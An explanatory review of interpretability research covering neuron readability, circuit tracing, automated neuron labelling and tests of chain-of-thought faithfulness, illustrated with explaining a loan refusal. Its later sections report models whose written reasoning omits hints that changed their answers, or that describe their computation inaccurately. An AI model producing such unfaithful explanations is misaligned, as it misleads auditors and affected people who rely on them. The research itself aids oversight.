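Cammarata examined small samples more closely, using strong activations, and estimates that about 97% of the neurons in them are not arbitrary mixtures. This differs from the 90% claim because a neuron can have several jobs without being an arbitrary mixture of them. He considers the exact percentage unimportant and included one because early readers felt lost without it. His loose treatment of the number weakens any comparison with 2023, as do the different models, tools and definitions that researchers used then. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore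 cannot all be a discovery about networks.

If IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) describes his view correctly, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to this kind of flexibility and thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* reports that he found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher and considered the essay little more than a hunch.

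### Tests on a 35-billion-parameter model

Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Cammarata had promised that the paper would give more detail on the trillion-parameter models, but its abstract describes results only for the Qwen model.

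Tigges and colleagues first checked how many activations matter. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so it may be possible to explain the model without the weak activations that make neurons look untidy. This measurement of what the model uses supports Cammarata's preference for strong activations.

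An average can hide large errors, however. If the original loss were 2.0, the rise would be 0.058 per token. That could mean that every correct token became about 6% less probable, or that 2% of them became 18 times less probable and the rest were unaffected. Whether a refused applicant gets a valid explanation may depend on which of these happened.

The second test examined what each neuron does. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drove a neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

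For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each one. A good description should be enough to predict the neuron's behaviour, so a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom contains what a given neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado.

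In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that a model had simulated, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

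These results answer much of the complaint that the essay was a hunch, at least for one model. They don't show what happens as models grow, because that requires comparing models of different sizes.

### More neurons per token in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), makes such a comparison for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It reverses the first test by Tigges and colleagues by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons per token a model must keep to stay within that limit.

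In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
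| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For explaining a decision, the number of neurons a model needs matters more than their share of the total. If each neuron needed for a single token were described in ten words, the explanation would be 140,000 words long for the smallest Gemma 3 model, or about nine hours of reading. For the largest, it would be almost three million words, or 190 hours. Even if every description were correct, there would be too many for anyone to finish reading. However, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed about 20 times as many neurons.

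Most of those neurons may be irrelevant to any particular question about the output. Many probably handle grammar or formatting, which an explanation of a loan refusal could leave out. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. A useful explanation could therefore involve fewer neurons than are needed to preserve all of a model's predictions.

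inneratom-ai also questions how much of the tidiness in mixture-of-experts models belongs to the neurons. An expert's neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two such models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and sorted the same tokens into groups by similarity, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron that sees mostly medical text will look like a medical neuron. In those two models, an explanation would also have to cover the router's choice. The check does not yet include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

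That model also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of active neurons kept under their rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12%. The model remains sparse by either count. inneratom-ai plans to test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but has not yet done so.

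### What neurons add to the output

Most studies describe a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic based on these inputs, but its effect on the output is simply to make the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

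In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron represents only one concept, because a neuron could still represent unrelated concepts in different contexts. But explaining a single decision involves only one context, so how often concepts overlap within a context is more relevant.

Facts were spread over many neurons, and the model usually got a fact wrong only after a large number of them were changed. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, although one might expect little visible connection under superposition. The fact can therefore still be interpreted, but the explanation has many parts.

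Neuron descriptions can be useful even when they don't provide a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model.

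### From legible parts to an explained decision

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, *Media Monitor* reports. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things, since someone can know what nearly every neuron does and still understand very little of how the neurons produce an answer together.

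Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file and the model recommends refusal. An auditor finds active neurons that are accurately described as responding to missed payments, formal letters, foreign surnames and bad news. These descriptions show which subjects the model detected, but not whether the missed payments or the surname led to the refusal. To find out, the auditor has to switch neurons off and see whether the recommendation changes. Missed payments might matter only when income is low, so testing one neuron at a time can miss the reason. Descriptions of MLP neurons also leave out the attention layers, which control what parts of the file reach each neuron.

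Small errors in neuron descriptions also accumulate. If each description had a 97% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, an explanation that relied on 20 neurons would be entirely right only 54% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, that would fall to 12%. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing the neurons an explanation uses, which takes extra runs of the model, but far fewer than testing every neuron.

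Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, he has said that some people took his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts also objected that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier. That seems too strong if the later results hold up, because researchers who can read neurons directly no longer need to train a second model and can avoid its approximation errors. They still have to work out how the neurons combine.

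Unfamiliar inputs are a further difficulty, because a description based on ordinary text may fail on them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original aim of the field was to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Researchers had found that explanations of neurons in an earlier language model changed with the dataset they used. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether interpretability techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably carries over.

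## Studies that trace single answers through large language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model's parts combine to produce a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers first replace the model's neurons with parts that are easier to interpret. They then calculate how strongly each part affects the others, discard the parts that matter least, and test the rest by changing the original model's internal activity.

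### Sparse features in place of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues did not trace neurons directly, because they expected superposition to make them hard to read. The usual remedy, the sparse autoencoder, takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces for a token, computes activations f for a much longer list of features, and rebuilds x from those activations:

$$f=g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+c$$

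The weights W and the offsets b and c come from training, and g sets weak activations to zero. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises active features, so only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature and give the feature a label such as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point, but tracing an answer requires knowing how activity at one point affects activity at another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that each autoencoder feature typically combines very many neurons, all of which respond nonlinearly, so there is no simple formula for the effect of one feature on another. They propose the transcoder, which has a similar structure but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features can then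 replace the layer's neurons in computing that output.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features miss roughly a fifth of the MLP layers' activity. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced that model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy to predict.

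### Building and pruning the graph

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it cannot explain the original's answers. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add fixed corrections, called error nodes, equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but it may reach that output in a different way.

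With attention fixed, each feature's effect on another is a multiplication. If feature s has activation a_s, and w is the combined weight of all the connections from s to feature t, then s contributes a_s times w. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

An attribution graph is a diagram of the contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens.

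Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph. It estimates each node's influence on the output by turning the contributions to every node into shares, multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths. Suppose 60% of the input to a "say Austin" feature comes from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 10% directly from "Dallas". If 80% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas" and 20% from an error node, the influence of "Dallas" is 10% + 60% × 80% = 58%. The error node has an influence of 12%, and nobody can interpret that part. If A is the table of all shares, a computer can add up every path at once:

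$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error nodes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
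|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the smaller graph loses a third of the score.

Researchers then group nodes that play the same role. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters here. The team grouped the nodes by hand because no automatic method it tried could produce all the groups it needed.

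### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step route through Texas and a memorised shortcut.

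The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then asked the same question about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence for the intermediate step. It is weaker evidence of how much the step normally contributes, because they suppressed the features by pushing them to negative values, a stronger change than switching them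 off.

### Where the 2025 method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

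Fixing the attention patterns leaves out how the model selects which parts of the text to draw on, and many answers depend on that step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three choices, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" showed that the model drew on the letter next to the right answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as right. A trace of a loan refusal could likewise show that the model drew on a line about missed payments without showing why it selected that line.

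Error nodes can hide the explanation as well. In one test, a user asked for malware in deliberately scrambled text, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on the model suppressing a feature. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it answers a question about a famous person partly because other features suppress them.

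The replacement model may also compute an answer differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies one cause in a small logical model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the same output but hid the actual steps. An auditor could therefore mistake a two-step inference for a shortcut. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this rewriting. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models.

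Researchers have since worked on several of these limits. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, lets outsiders build and test attribution graphs for any model with trained transcoders. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method for tracing attention, and in 2026, Shu and colleagues proposed replacement models that aim to cover attention too. Others avoid reconstruction error by going back to analyzing neurons directly.

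### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because they used the output of the whole MLP layer as the alternative. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output.

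The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". Arora and colleagues measured the model's preference m, which is its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

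If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything set to average and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit set to average and the rest left intact. It should be close to zero, because a high value means that neurons outside the circuit can also produce the preference.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. The method requires no transcoder and scores all neurons with a single backward pass, which carries credit from the output back through the layers. The older method needed ten passes. The circuit can be this small because the test concerns one contrast between two verbs. inneratom-ai needed tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token to preserve all of a model's predictions. A loan decision is also a contrast, between approval and refusal,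 but it probably depends on more of the input than the choice of verb does.

Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 links between neurons to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

They also repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of the model. The program found 257 high-scoring neurons, and the team picked 23 of them with informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, although the model and the type of component were both different. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

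Neurons can therefore have large and understandable effects on an answer. But the team chose the 23 most readable neurons of the 257 and picked the strength of each change from a range, which makes the circuit look simpler than it is. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it has the same limitation as Anthropic's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

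### Automatic labels

By April 2026 the same team had automated the grouping and labelling. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first works out which words in the prompt drove each neuron and which output tokens it made more likely. The system then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes labels for each group. A second language model reads each label and predicts the group's measurements, and the label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

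The team compared these labels with an expert's on eight groups from the Dallas circuit. For the words that drove a group, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the language model's 0.774. For the effect on the output, the expert's labels averaged 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. The comparison favours the language model because the system kept the best of 20 attempts and another model judged the result. A person might write a label that other people understand better but that the judge uses less well.

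The groups also affected the model's answers. Before any group was switched off, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, which means that much of the model's support for it came from elsewhere.

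A harder test used a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. ADAG grouped and labelled the neurons involved, and the team then switched off or doubled each group. With no group changed, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Automatic label | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
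| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label predicts its group's effect well, but the last two would mislead an auditor. Judging by its label, switching off the "medication safety deflection" group should make harmful answers more common, but they disappeared. Switching off the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the rate of harmful answers. Each figure comes from 50 answers, with a margin of about six percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. Arora and colleagues suggest that the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" helps the model follow instructions in general.

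People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They noticed because they could check arithmetic features against every possible two-digit sum. The same check isn't possible for loan files or requests for advice, because nobody can list every possible one.

### Agents that run their own experiments

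An agent can go further than a labelling program by forming a hypothesis about a component and designing an experiment to test it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits from small networks and measured how often they explained the circuits' parts correctly. The networks had been trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the correct explanations were available.

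The best of four language models assigned 79% of the components to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for written descriptions was only 0.59 out of 1, with half credit for partly correct ones. The best model identified what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. These circuits averaged two components, compared with 257 neurons in the Dallas example.

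The stronger agents usually started with hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code did not run or they left a hypothesis unresolved. One agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a real circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Newer models may do better, particularly at writing code that runs.

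Agreement with human experts can overstate an agent's ability. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain circuits from six published analyses, and its results looked competitive with the experts'. But its language model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Giving the same model a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt worked about as well as letting it design its own experiments.

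The experts' explanations were not always right either. One analysis had described an attention component as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. They propose testing explanations without an expert, by checking whether components with the same supposed function can replace each other in the model.

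Automation shifts part of the problem to a second model, which is itself hard to explain and whose explanations the reader has to trust. Testing those explanations on the original model reduces this problem. Anyone can switch off a group of neurons and count the harmful answers without knowing how the labelling model chose its words, and this is how the misleading labels in ADAG were found. But agents are least reliable at the testing stage, so a person or a separate program would have to check that the experiment ran properly and could have refuted the explanation.

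### Sufficient circuits and complete ones

Barez and colleagues state in their survey of the field that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. They also warn that a circuit can be sufficient for a set of test examples without being complete, because the model may have backup routes or behave differently in unusual cases. For example, an auditor might find a circuit that leads from missed payments to a loan refusal and reproduces the decision on its own. A second circuit that responds to the applicant's surname might also have been enough to produce the refusal, in which case an auditor who stopped after the first would wrongly clear the model of discrimination.

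Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined. For example, researchers who report finding no deception circuit should add that they searched only the top 10% of nodes and links by attribution score. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that their own method would quite probably miss a computation that matters for safety.

Studying one network more thoroughly does not guarantee a final explanation. The survey cites small networks trained on group operations, a type of algebra problem. Researchers published a detailed account of how these networks work in 2023. Others called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and a third team found both incomplete in 2025.

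Barez and colleagues expect automation to allow far more systematic analysis than inspection by hand. But a system that monitors a model's internal activity would have to select which of millions of features to watch, and it could flag legitimate reasoning as suspicious. The survey also reports that some current tools for reading a model's activity gave agents no clear advantage over studying the model's answers alone.

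### Tracing a million answers a day

Ameisen and colleagues report that the computation for a full attribution graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, so a graph needs roughly one backward pass per active feature. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, tracing a one-token decision from a 100-token prompt would take about 23,500 passes. The estimates below assume 0.1 seconds per pass, the same time the slower model takes for one evaluation in the earlier example of an institution that makes a million decisions a day.

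| Task | Work for one decision | Needed for a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a full attribution graph | 23,500 passes, or 39 minutes | 27,000 machines |
| Trace the links among 257 neurons | About 260 passes, or 26 seconds | 300 machines |
| Score the neurons without links | One run and one backward pass, or 0.2 seconds | 3 machines |
| Interpret the graph by hand | Three hours | 375,000 people working eight hours a day |

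The second row is based on one extra pass per neuron, and the last uses three hours for "a few hours." Processing passes in batches could reduce the machine time considerably. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a shortcut that follows only the most influential nodes. With a limit of 1,000 nodes, a trace would take under two minutes.

An institution that uses a transcoder must also train one for each version of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. A hundred processors could finish the larger job in less than two days, which is little computing time compared with running a million traces a day.

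Computing the trace is therefore possible but takes a lot of computation, though much less with neurons. Interpreting it is the larger obstacle. Researchers can write some labels in advance and reuse them, but components combine differently from one answer to the next. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built made an average of 14 tool calls per component, including experiments. At that rate, explaining all 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would take about 3,650 calls, and explaining the 23 that the team picked would take about 330.

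Longer answers take more work to trace. A 5,000-token chain of reasoning would involve about 1.2 million active features, and computing the full graph would take 33 hours at the same speed. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that tracing reasoning this long would require a better method and better ways to interpret the results.

If the institution traced only the 1% of decisions that people contest, about 270 machines could compute the 10,000 full graphs, but interpreting them by hand would still take 3,750 people. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported, these people would reach a satisfying explanation for about 2,500 of the decisions.

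## Tests of the reasons that models write for themselves

Interpreting a single trace by hand takes hours, but a language model can write out its reasons for every answer. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a lot of it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such text "pre-interpreted" because it is already in plain language and nobody has to label neurons first, but adds that chain of thought can explain only systems that actually reason this way.

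Chain of thought also seems to solve the problem of scale. A reasoning model writes the text anyway, so keeping a record of every decision takes almost no extra computation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Their median reasoning lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At about four bytes per token, a million such records would take up 3 to 15 gigabytes. A bank could store the reasoning behind every refusal and look it up when an applicant complains.

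Many researchers already treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In about 22% of them, a central claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's internal computation. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

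Barez and colleagues object that a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced the answer. For example, a model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. Circuit tracing has also revealed omissions. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as in school arithmetic.

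### Inserting a hint

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a biology question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and the model answers C. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning gives only biological grounds for C, it probably omits the reason the answer changed.

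The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young ran 35,856 questions with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%.

Hints can be less obvious than a professor's opinion. In 2023, Turpin and others arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but never mentioned it in their explanations.

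### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted mistakes, let the model continue from there and checked whether its answer changed.

In one test by Lanham and colleagues, changing a number in a model's written reasoning changed its answer. The model had to calculate what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It multiplied the two percentages and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the altered sentence, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options.

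The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately, so the benefit of the reasoning did not come merely from extra computing time.

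Editing tests may be flawed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows any answer stated in it, even if the earlier steps support a different one. The altered Huhulian reasoning ended by naming 4.67% as the correct choice, so the model may have copied that figure. If so, the test shows that the final sentence affected the answer, but it shows little about whether the calculation did.

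### The 2023 result on model size

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they wrote out their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the reasoning mattered less as the models grew and as the sums got easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

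This result does not show that larger models write less truthful explanations. On the easiest science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its two answers must have agreed at least 92% of the time, however good the reasoning was. Small models can also keep the same answer for a trivial reason, such as a preference for option A. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrected for such preferences, and the less capable models no longer had high unfaithfulness scores.

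A model can also give a true explanation that it did not need in order to decide. Suppose it decides to refuse a loan as soon as it reads about missed payments, then writes that missed payments were the reason. Deleting the explanation would not change the decision, so the explanation would fail the test despite being correct. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore distinguish between whether an answer depends on the text and whether the text describes how the model decided.

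### Hint tests on reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave hints to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, seven of which are shown in the table. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table lists both the total and the number used.

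| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 billion | 37 billion | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 32 billion | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 7 billion | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 56.3% |
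| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 39.7% |

The number of parameters used per token accounted for only 7% of the variation between models. The wording of the hint had a large effect. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in Young's test as in the 2025 study, and Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model may explain the difference. The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison. Young's main judge, a language model, rated the larger OLMo model more faithful than the smaller one, by 81.0% to 56.9%. A second method, which searched for keywords before consulting a panel of models, rated the smaller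 one more faithful, by 80.2% to 71.9%.

In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that cut-off outputs may slightly exaggerate the gap for some models. A bank that saved only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments, and an applicant who received only the final answer would usually not see one.

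### Steps written after the answer is settled

A reasoning model may settle on an answer long before it stops writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through: reading the model's internal activity, forcing it to answer early, and having a second model read the text so far. On general exam questions, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the beginning, well before the text revealed it. The paper's measure of this gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.42–0.51 on those questions but only about 0.01 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.33–0.44 to about 0.2.

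Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often becomes stable in a single step, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. A person reading the full record might think those later steps contributed to the decision. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that steps with little influence are also mixed in with influential ones, so cutting off the end doesn't remove them all.

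Training may affect faithfulness more than size does. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful than the 685-billion-parameter V3.2. In its sample, the best predictor of faithfulness was whether developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train the model to reason. However, models from the Grok and Gemini families did not fit this pattern.

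### Explanations that get better with size

Larger models do better on tests of whether a model can describe its own decisions. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words into questions for 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that changed their answers. When they added "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground, one model changed its answer on whether he was outdoors from uncertain to yes. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

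A model could pass a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted mentions of words that made no difference to the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.48. Explanations that mentioned all 100 words would not show which ones mattered. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure that Siegel and colleagues used.

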